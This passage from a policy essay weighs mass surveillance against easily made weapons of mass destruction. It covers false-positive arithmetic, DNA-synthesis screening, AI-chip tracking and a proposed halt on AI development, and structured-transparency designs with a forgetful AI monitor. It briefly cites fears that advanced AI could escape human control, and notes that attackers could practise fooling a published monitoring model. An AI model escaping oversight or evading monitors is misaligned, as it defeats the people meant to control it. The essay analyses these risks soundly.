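| Second check | 82,000 | 8,037 | 163 |
| Third check | 820 | 7,957 | 243 |

This is a strong reply to the worry about false alarms. Three good checks reduce the number of innocent people wrongly flagged from a thousand for each attacker to about one for every ten attackers. If the second check took an hour per alert, 4,600 full-time staff could handle all 8.2 million alerts in a year.

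Each check helps protect innocent people but also lets a few more attackers go, which makes it harder to reach the sensitivity needed against a weapon that one person could use to destroy civilization. The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If the software wrongly flags a teacher preparing a chemistry lesson, an officer watching the same recording may make the same mistake. A second check adds most when it uses different evidence, such as the school's confirmation of what she teaches.

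It could also help to watch for acts that show somebody is building a weapon, instead of using their friends, beliefs or reading to judge what kind of person they are. An act such as connecting a battery to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass is much rarer than a trait such as anger.

The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) supports this approach. In its account, investigators can judge capability from things like training and the purchase of suspect items, but must infer intent from someone's associations or reading. It considers judgements of intent much more subjective and more dangerous to privacy. It also found that behaviour and bodily signals gave fairly good evidence of simple emotions, weak evidence of deception, and no evidence of terrorist intent, which a monitoring system would most need to detect.

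But people perform many acts. If the freedom tag's software judged one short clip a minute for 16 hours a day, it would make about 350,000 judgements per person per year. To keep the yearly false-positive rate per person at 0.1 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about three clips in a billion, if its mistakes were independent. Waiting for a distinctive act also leaves less time to stop it.

### Lie detectors and data mining

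The best-known worked example of screening for rare threats is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on lie-detector tests. A polygraph records signals such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy was using it to look for spies in its laboratories. In the example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supports.

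If the examiners set the test to catch most of the ten spies, it catches eight, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and the laboratories have to suspect about a sixth of their staff. If the examiners set it so that fewer loyal employees fail, only 39 do, but eight of the spies pass.

This example assumes one attacker per thousand people, a thousand times the rate in Bostrom's example. If we apply the two settings to the whole world with one attacker per million people, the results are far worse. The sensitive setting flags 1.3 billion innocent people and catches 6,560 attackers. The strict setting flags 32 million innocent people, almost 20,000 for each attacker it catches, and misses 6,560 attackers.

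Polygraphs are a poor guide to what future technologies could do. They measure arousal, and an honest person may be nervous. Most of the 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy involved mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a specific event. Screening questions are vaguer, and an employee may not know whether an old conversation counts as revealing a secret. But any imperfect test has the same trade-off between the two kinds of error.

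Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test because they have a more accurate one for patients who test positive. Officials who used polygraphs to screen for spies had no such follow-up test. The reviewers saw good theoretical reasons to combine several methods, but they found no serious studies of how well this worked. They thought polygraphs might still deter some spies and prompt confessions, but warned that too much faith in the test could lead officials to relax other precautions.

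Data mining, which means searching large databases for revealing patterns, raises similar problems. Banks use it successfully against credit-card fraud, but the National Research Council's 2008 report explains why that success is hard to repeat with terrorism. Fraud is common, so there are many confirmed cases on which to train the software. A bank can also clear up a false alarm by calling the customer, and it can tolerate missing some thefts. Confirmed terrorists are rare, and their records look much like everyone else's.

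The report concluded that neither data mining nor any other known method could feasibly identify terrorists automatically. It found more promise in helping analysts search for patterns they already had reason to think dangerous. Terrorists who learned to avoid these patterns would have to use unproven methods, which could make them fail. Researchers can test such a search by hiding the records of past attackers, such as the 11 September hijackers, in a large database and seeing whether the software finds them. A system that fails this test is not worth building, but passing it is little evidence that the system would detect an attack nobody has tried before, such as a black ball.

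### The American telephone records programme

The US National Security Agency ran one of the largest attempts to find unknown plotters in data about ordinary people. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the agency continuously collected records of most Americans' calls, but not their content. Analysts started with a number they already suspected and traced its contacts outwards, at one time up to three steps. If every number has 75 new contacts, three steps reach about 420,000 numbers, nearly all belonging to people with no connection to terrorism.

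The board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and its members received classified briefings. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. They recommended ending the programme.

Rachel Brand, a member who disagreed with that recommendation, argued that a preventive programme could be worth having even if it had not yet stopped an attack. This is reasonable because plots are rare, so a useful programme could go several years without stopping one. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the agency request narrower sets of records from phone companies instead. The replacement cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.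 The agency stopped using it in 2019.

This history is good evidence against using call records to discover plots, but weaker evidence against monitoring in general. Call records show who knows whom, so they reveal almost nothing about someone who works alone. The freedom tag would show what that person was doing with his hands.

### Predicting crime and detecting gunshots

Police have tried to predict ordinary crime, which is far more common than terrorism. In 2023, the news site The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction gave a place and time where a certain type of crime was likely. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a crime later reported.

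Chicago installed microphones to detect gunfire, an act that should be easier to recognize than an intention. The city's inspector general reported in 2021 that about 9 per cent of the alerts led police to evidence of a gun crime. Some of the other alerts may have been real shots that left no evidence. One in eleven is much better than one in a thousand, but guns are fired in Chicago every day. If the microphones had to detect a sound that occurred once in ten years, nearly every alert would be false.

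### What AI changes

The National Research Council reached its conclusion about automated identification in 2008, and AI has since weakened one of the reasons for it. Much of the information about terrorists was in free text, video and sound recordings, which the software of the time handled badly. AI models in 2026 can analyse all three. They can also use the context of an act, such as whether the person mixing chemicals is standing in front of a class. These abilities should reduce both false positives and costs.

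Lower costs can improve accuracy, because monitors can examine each alert for longer. If a second look by an AI model cost $10 for each of the 8.2 million innocent people in the example, the total would be $82 million, a tiny part of what the tags would cost. But if the same model made both judgements, it might repeat its mistake.

AI helps less with sensitivity because developers still have few or no real attacks to learn from. They can invent examples, but these will reflect their own ideas about what an attacker would do. No published test shows that any AI system can find would-be mass killers in a general population at close to the accuracy these calculations require. Most plausibly, AI will make false alarms much more manageable but leave the rate of missed attackers uncertain.

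That rate also depends on how attackers respond. The National Research Council expected terrorist groups to deliberately try to hide their identities and activities. A system may therefore be less sensitive against people who know it exists than it was in a test. The attackers it misses may also be the most careful and capable, so missing 1 per cent of attackers could leave more than 1 per cent of the danger.

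### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist. It later cleared him, and he received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had helped investigators analyse the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

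If the FBI was right, the case shows how hard it can be to find an attacker even when the base rate is high. More than a hundred people had access to the flask that the FBI identified as the source, so investigators were looking for one person among perhaps a few hundred. They also knew that a crime had been committed. They still suspected the wrong man first and took almost seven years. Ivins passed a polygraph test in 2002, and the FBI later said he had used countermeasures.

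Entry records from shortly before the letters went out showed that Ivins was spending unusually long hours in his laboratory at night. But scientists often work late, and his job gave him access to anthrax. The records looked suspicious only once investigators knew about the attack and were looking for someone who could have prepared it.

Bostrom notes that controls on access have become more important since the letters. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must now assess whether employees with access to the pathogens are suitable, and federal agencies also vet those employees. These checks cover far fewer people than a freedom tag would, but anyone who expected to fail could look for work in a country with laxer rules.

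## Monitoring materials, laboratories and computers instead of people

Background checks on scientists who handle anthrax are a form of chokepoint monitoring. They leave almost everyone else alone, because nobody can make an anthrax weapon without first getting anthrax. Measures like this can replace pervasive monitoring only if the dangerous activity needs something scarce that inspectors can identify and somebody can control. It must also be hard to substitute, or attackers will use something else.

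Where this condition holds, false alarms are far easier to manage. Suppose every attacker has to buy from suppliers with a million customers in total. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people a year would then flag about 1,000 customers, few enough for investigators to visit each one, instead of 8.2 million members of the public.

### Uranium, glass and batteries

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. Raising the share takes a large industrial plant, which is hard to build and hide. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared enrichment.

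The system has failed mainly when governments worked against it. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme alongside its declared sites until the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. In June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the material was. An individual without a country's territory and industry would find it much harder to run an enrichment programme.

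The glass-and-battery bomb meets no part of the condition. Bostrom adds that restrictions can fail when too many parts of the economy need an ingredient, even if it is not found everywhere. A chokepoint can also weaken over time, as the one for uranium might if laser isotope separation made enrichment cheap.

| What the activity needs | Scarce? | Identifiable? | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if governments admit inspectors |
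| Synthetic DNA | Partly, since few companies make complex genes | Partly, since software must recognize dangerous sequences | Partly, since rules differ between countries |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, for now | Yes, in large clusters | Not yet internationally |
| Glass, metal and a battery | No | No, since innocent uses look the same | No |

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA by mail from companies that make it. In 2002, researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which alerted people to the danger. By the mid-2000s, private organizations had written screening software that companies could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

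A DNA synthesis company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It needs to know about the customer because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same sequence. American government guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks companies to verify that everyone who receives a sequence of concern is legitimate and to keep records of the transfer.

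On 5 November 2026, the White House made much of this compulsory for scientists with federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. These scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that NIST has tested, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorized. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

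The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NIST's duties depend on its funding, and a later president could revise the policy. Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests. Many of the companies that would have to comply want such a law because they now compete with rivals that save money by not screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

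Nobody knows exactly how many orders go unchecked, but ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), published before the new policy, cites an expert estimate of 20 per cent. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, sets a goal of more than 80 per cent of companies screening by 2030. The estimate is for orders rather than companies, and a few large companies may handle most orders, so it does not mean that the goal is nearly met.

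IFP also wants 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If we read that as a 90 per cent chance of detection at each company that screens, an order sent to a random provider would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. This would deter many people and alert the police to others. But 72 per cent is far below the roughly 99.99 per cent needed against a weapon with which one person could destroy civilization. Screening does not have to provide all of that protection by itself, because most people who want such a weapon would lack the skill to turn DNA into a pathogen.

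IFP calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in biology because "almost every" route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. Controls on synthetic DNA would still miss the few routes that don't. About 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so American rules alone leave a large part of the market uncovered. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American requirements to influence foreign companies that want to sell in the United States. She notes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and warns that established companies could capture the regulators.

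### Vetting the people in laboratories

The United States vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, starting with fingerprints, which the FBI uses to look for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction. Employers also assess the suitability of people who work with a shorter list of agents, which includes anthrax, and continue to do so for as long as those people have access.

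The case of Bruce Ivins, who the FBI believes sent the anthrax letters, shows why a criminal record check is not enough. In 2011, a panel of experts who had read his psychiatric records concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. Better vetting might have stopped him, but only by looking into his medical history. If scientists expect their employers to read such records, some will avoid treatment.

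Officials can also examine experiments instead of people. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes an American policy that treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting the risks of the rest.

None of this covers laboratories that officials don't know about. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. In Reedley, California, a city inspector discovered one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse.

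Biosecurity groups are already looking for further chokepoints. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, admit that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel is starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes). It also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. These checks still concern people who do biology, but a growing number of businesses must watch their customers.

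### Finding AI chips and checking their use

Some researchers want similar controls on the chips that companies use to train advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) fear that AI much more capable than people would escape human control and that malicious people could use AI to make biological weapons. They work for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

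Advanced chips are a promising chokepoint because only a few companies can make them, and training the most capable models takes many thousands at once. Manufacturers could record who bought each chip, and inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips there. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling.

A chip could also help prove its location between visits. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner could delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

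Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training, while their owner keeps a record of the training. Inspectors then pick some chips, repeat a short stretch of the recorded training, and check that the resulting model has the same fingerprint. If it does, they can work out how much computing went into the model. Inspectors could also measure the traffic between groups of chips, because training one large model usually requires much faster communication than answering users' questions.

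No treaty yet requires any of these checks, and Barnett and Scher list the monitoring of known chips among their open research questions. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They would eventually use it to impose a halt until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

MIRI's team published a more specific plan in November 2025, a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform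 10²⁴ calculations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the ban.

The draft also forbids research that would bring artificial general intelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips without knowing much about anybody, but to enforce a ban on research they have to know what particular people are working on.

| Measure | Whom or what overseers watch | What they could learn |
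|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection | Nuclear plants and their staff | The amount and location of material |
| DNA screening | Buyers of synthetic DNA | The sequence ordered and the buyer's identity |
| Laboratory vetting | Staff with access to pathogens | Criminal and sometimes medical history |
| Chip tracking | Owners of large clusters | Where the chips are |
| Checks on chip use | AI companies | How much training they do |
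| Limits on AI research | AI researchers | What they study and discuss |
| Freedom tag | Everyone | Nearly everything a person says and does |

Most people would hardly notice anything above the bottom row. The checks on chip use could become much more intrusive if they let officials read people's conversations with AI systems, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors can verify the computing without seeing its content.

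### When the same capability needs fewer chips

The scarcity of chips protects nobody if a dangerous model can run or train on a few of them. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today. If the trend continued, the number of H100s needed to train it within a year would fall as follows:

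| Years from now | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 125 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 |

After six years, somebody could train the model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Epoch's estimate ranges from five to 14 months, so this could take less than four years or more than ten. Soon afterwards, a handful of expensive gaming cards would have enough raw speed, although they have less memory and slower connections.

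Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to register small businesses, universities and eventually people with powerful home computers. They could instead try to stop the research that makes training more efficient. The draft does this, which is why it has to restrict researchers as well as machines. If governments did neither, almost anyone could eventually get the capability.

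The regime would therefore tend to expand, but not necessarily as far as the freedom tag. The halving rate comes from years when companies were spending heavily on experiments, and a ban on large experiments might slow it. Officials could also stop restricting a capability once society had a defence against it. But Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, and the draft warns that advances in AI methods could make the agreement less effective, so signatories should expect later requests for wider powers.

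Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in under their proposed halt as medium. They give the same rating to continued private development with little regulation, and a higher one to an American government project that tries to win the race. These are judgements by people who favour the halt, but they deserve credit for not rating its risk as low.

### Preparing for attacks instead of restricting access

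The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They want governments to protect against catastrophe mainly by building resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

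Narayanan and Kapoor worry partly about power. If only a few companies or governments are allowed to have a technology, they become richer and harder to challenge, and everyone depends on their competence. Restrictions also become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences at the point of attack. For example, a request to an AI model for a persuasive email does not always show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links and block the message.

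This objection is stronger for AI chips than for DNA, because restrictions concentrate power most when they limit who may use a technology at all. Someone without access to a large cluster cannot build a competing model, whereas a legitimate biologist who passes a customer check still gets her DNA. IFP aims to make access cheap and easy for such customers.

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster instead of slowing technology in general. He favours defences that people can use without a central authority, such as better air filtration and more secure software. But in a 2025 follow-up, he also considered controls on hardware as a last resort against dangerous AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies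 renewed their permission every week. The permission would apply to all the chips or none, so that nobody could use it to switch off one rival.

Protection against disease works even when nobody knows who the attacker is. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the American screening policy, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Such defences can be cheap compared with universal surveillance. If a reusable respirator cost $30, one for everybody in the world would cost about $250 billion, less than a quarter of the annual cost of the freedom tags. People would still need enough warning to put the respirators on.

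Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because they think some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They also think an easily made nuclear bomb might have no affordable defence. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a bomb is imaginary and that restrictions do harm now. The disagreement is partly about how likely such weapons are and partly about whether defences would be ready before an attack.

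Bostrom supports both approaches as a start. He suggests better tracking of key materials and equipment, closer monitoring of scientists in laboratories, stricter customer checks, and more background checks. He would also promote disease monitoring, public health and air filtration. He thinks it could be prudent to begin with such measures in the areas where a black ball seems most likely to appear. But he warns that the protection they offer covers "only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary".

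## Keeping a surveillance system to its purpose

General protection against easily made weapons would need a system that monitored nearly everything people did, and a government that owned one would find many other uses for it. Using a system for purposes other than the one that justified building it is called function creep.

Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggested a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale. An information science student replied that governments would soon lobby to use it against conventional terrorism, and that it would end up general-purpose. Each expansion could look reasonable. If the software can recognize a bomb that would kill a million people, it is hard to explain to the families of 20 murder victims why it has to ignore smaller bombs.

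Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and wartime security. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the identity card records, and police routinely asked motorists for their cards. The government abolished the cards in 1952.

A system's purpose can also change without a new law. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI demand records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials later argued that everyone's telephone records were relevant because some would probably matter to a future investigation. In *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program* (2013), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Julian Sanchez points out that one of the act's authors rejected this reading. He also cites the Justice Department's inspector general, who found that FBI staff had misused their powers to obtain call records. Staff had made false statements to a court and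 improperly acquired journalists' records, and some superiors had tried to cover this up.

Better analysis can expand a government's power over people, just as a new law can. Ball recalls that the NSA spent billions of dollars on mass collection and could point to only one result, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy their liberties thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". If AI can search old records that nobody had time to read, a government gains new power without installing more cameras.

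### Turnkey totalitarianism

Sanchez asks readers to imagine compulsory cameras in every home, which the police can switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police scrupulously obeyed this rule for many years, the cameras would by then be difficult to remove, and they would be "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands. Sanchez notes that misuse could result from panic, or from officials who are too confident that they know what is good for the public, as well as from malice.

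William Binney, a former NSA official, warned of a "turnkey totalitarian state" in 2012, and Salon used *Turnkey totalitarianism* as the headline for this argument in 2013. The term describes the danger that a system built with restraint is ready for a worse successor to use. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's example when he considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this creates a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned".

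The present government's good behaviour is weak reassurance that the cameras won't be abused later. If each new government had an independent 2 per cent chance of being willing to abuse them, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one of the next 20 would be willing.

Putting a camera in every home would take years, giving opponents time to object. The warrant rule is only a line in a statute and perhaps a setting in some software, so a new government could remove it in a day. Designers who want the restraint to last have to build it into the system itself.

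### How structured transparency would work

Structured transparency lets an overseer learn only the specific facts it is entitled to, and requires several parties to release them. Bostrom suggests it as a way to make a surveillance system harder to misuse. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues explain the general idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) with the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

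A surveillance video that shows a suspect was at a station also shows everyone else who was there. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, which is that somebody who receives a recording can usually do what they like with it. A government could appoint an overseer to prevent this, but the overseer would also have to see the recordings and could misuse them. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

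The following design applies their ideas to the freedom tag. It is an illustration, and nobody has built it:

1. The tag encrypts each recording before uploading it. One copy goes to an automated monitor and another into storage.
2. The monitor, an AI model in a sealed computer, checks its copy for a short list of acts, such as assembling a particular weapon. It can output only "alert" or "no alert", and then it erases its memory.
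3. After an alert, officers still cannot watch the stored copy. Five independent bodies, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and a privacy regulator, each hold part of the key, and any three of them can unlock the recording together.
4. The system deletes every recording that has not caused an alert within a day.
5. Auditors test the software, publish the number of alerts and unlocked recordings, and let the public check that the approved version is still running.

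To split the key, a computer treats it as a number and draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each of the five bodies receives one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three bodies can work out where it crosses the axis and recover the key. With only two points, the parabola could cross the axis at any height, so two bodies learn nothing about the key. Each recording needs its own key because a shared key, once recovered, would unlock every recording.

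### An AI monitor that forgets

Human officers remember what they see in recordings and can misuse their access for personal reasons, which software does not have. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the paper on structured transparency, said in a 2018 talk that NSA staff had looked up their partners and former partners often enough for the agency to have a slang term for it, "LoveInt".

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using AI models as go-betweens for people who do not trust each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, the exact question, and a rule that limits the model's output to "first" or "second". The model keeps no record of the conversation. In an extreme version, a chip containing one fixed model sits in a metal cage that blocks radio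 signals. The chip can only output a number from one to ten, and its owners erase its memory by cutting the power.

Researchers have since built working versions with ordinary hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that handles structured and unstructured data, and reports negligible leaks in three applications, with performance less than six percentage points below normal. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs in an isolated part of a computer, answers true-or-false questions about private data, and signs its answers so that others can check where they came from. The auditor correctly distinguished compliant from non-compliant software. Neither system was tested on finding a person who was trying to hide a weapon.

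Restricting a monitor to yes-or-no answers protects people only if nobody can keep changing the question. In principle, 33 yes-or-no questions can single out one person among 8.2 billion, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The design therefore has to fix in advance the list of acts the monitor checks for.

Some searches can be done without a monitor seeing all the data. Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who hits several banks. Police traditionally collect tens of thousands of phone records from the towers near each bank and look for a number that appears in all of them. In 2014, researchers showed how to find the matching names while the records stayed encrypted, so that police might learn one or two names and nothing about anyone else. This works well when investigators know what they are matching, but it would not find someone building a weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery.

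Differential privacy, a popular way of protecting personal data in statistics, would also be of limited use. It adds randomness so that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by only a limited factor, often about three when the protection is strong. But a monitor's alerts have to depend heavily on one person's data. If a monitor flags 99 per cent of attackers and 0.1 per cent of innocent people, an attacker is 990 times as likely to trigger an alert as an innocent person. Auditors could use differential privacy for the statistics they publish, but applying it to the alerts would make them nearly useless.

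### What the safeguards cannot prevent

Each part of the design blocks some abuses and leaves others open:

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hackers and technicians watching stored recordings | Spying by whoever controls the tag's software |
| A monitor that forgets | Officers browsing private lives or compiling files | A search for new targets after somebody changes the list |
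| A split key | One agency or officer unlocking recordings alone | Unlocking by three bodies under the same control |
| Deletion | A later government searching the past | Storage of everything from the day it takes power |
| Public audit | Secret changes to the software | Open changes that the law allows |

Changing the list is the most serious of these abuses. If a legislature adds "organizing an unauthorized march" to the list of acts, the encryption still works, the monitor still deletes data as designed, and the auditors truthfully confirm that the system is following the law. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, describing their tools as "morally agnostic" and saying that people should always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

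Engineers could make the list permanent by building it into the chips, but then nobody could add a newly invented weapon. Somebody must be able to change the list, and might have to do so quickly, since Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days. A long public debate before every change would protect citizens better, but the change could then come too late to stop an attack. As a compromise, emergency additions could expire after a few days unless the key-holders and the legislature renewed them, though a government could still declare one emergency after another.

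Splitting the key helps most when the bodies that hold it are independent. If each of the five has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured by a would-be tyrant, the probability that at least three are captured is about 0.9 per cent. If half of each body's risk instead comes from a single event, such as a coup, that would capture all five at once, this probability rises to about 5 per cent, even though each body's own risk is still 10 per cent. Adding more domestic bodies would hardly reduce it. Adding a foreign key-holder might, though few governments would let another country decide when their police can watch a recording.

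Even if the key-holders are honest, their approval could become a formality. The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flagged 8.2 million people a year, or about 22,500 a day. Judges could not examine that many recordings, so they would probably delegate the decision to junior staff or to more software.

Distrust is a problem even without abuse, because people who feel watched may become more guarded. The student who answered Leong doubted that people would believe the privacy guarantees, and thought rumours of abuse would make matters worse. People can see a sniffer dog and hear whether it barks, but hardly anyone can check what a sealed computer does with a video of their bedroom.

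Publishing the software and the model would help experts check the system, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers could then practise fooling the model on their own computers. Garfinkel describes a partial solution from a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll. An agency can keep its rules secret and still show that it is following the approved version by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The public would still have to trust whoever approved the rules.

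The technical guarantees are also weaker than those of ordinary encryption, which rests on well-studied mathematical problems. Shumailov and colleagues call theirs "heuristic". When they wrote, the leading AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee that private data was erased, so operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again. An attacker might also get some information from a sealed computer's timing or power use.

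Finally, Bostrom notes that a system that never goes wrong might still inspire other governments to build their own without the democratic safeguards.

### China's health codes

The Chinese health codes were an unusually clear case of function creep. From February 2020, cities required residents to use a phone app that showed a green, yellow or red code. A green code let them enter shops and board trains, while a red one usually meant quarantine.

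In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had not been near an infected person. The city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors. Of those, 446 had scanned a QR code on arriving in the city. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a copy of one of the city's QR codes that someone had sent them. The authorities punished five officials.

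The code already had one feature of structured transparency, because a shopkeeper saw only a colour and learned nothing about the customer's health or travels. This protected customers from nosy shopkeepers, but not from the officials who decided what made a code red. Requiring a doctor outside the city government to approve each red code might have stopped the abuse, or at least forced the officials to find a doctor willing to cooperate.

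The depositors discovered the trick quickly because the red codes appeared on their own phones and they could compare what they saw. They were also ordinary savers, many Chinese people sympathized with them, and the national authorities could blame local officials. An alert from a freedom tag would go only to the authorities, so its victims might never find out that somebody had redefined the target.

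The government stopped requiring the codes in most places in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy after widespread protests and rising infections. The state's phone companies closed a related app that tracked travel between cities and promised to delete its data, but outsiders cannot verify that they did.

Withdrawing the codes was relatively easy because they had become a daily nuisance for nearly everyone and made little sense once the government stopped trying to contain the virus. A system for preventing rare attacks would have no such end point, and if no attack took place, its supporters could say it was working. China kept the cameras and police databases it had built for other purposes, so people regained some freedom of movement but remained under heavy surveillance.

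### Britain's abolished identity cards

Britain's second attempt at identity cards ended before most people had one; about 15,000 people had bought a card. In 2006, Tony Blair's Labour government passed a law for a national register that would hold fingerprints, past addresses and other details. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats promised to abolish the register. They formed a coalition in May 2010, and Parliament repealed the law that December. In early 2011, officials destroyed the hard disks that held the register.

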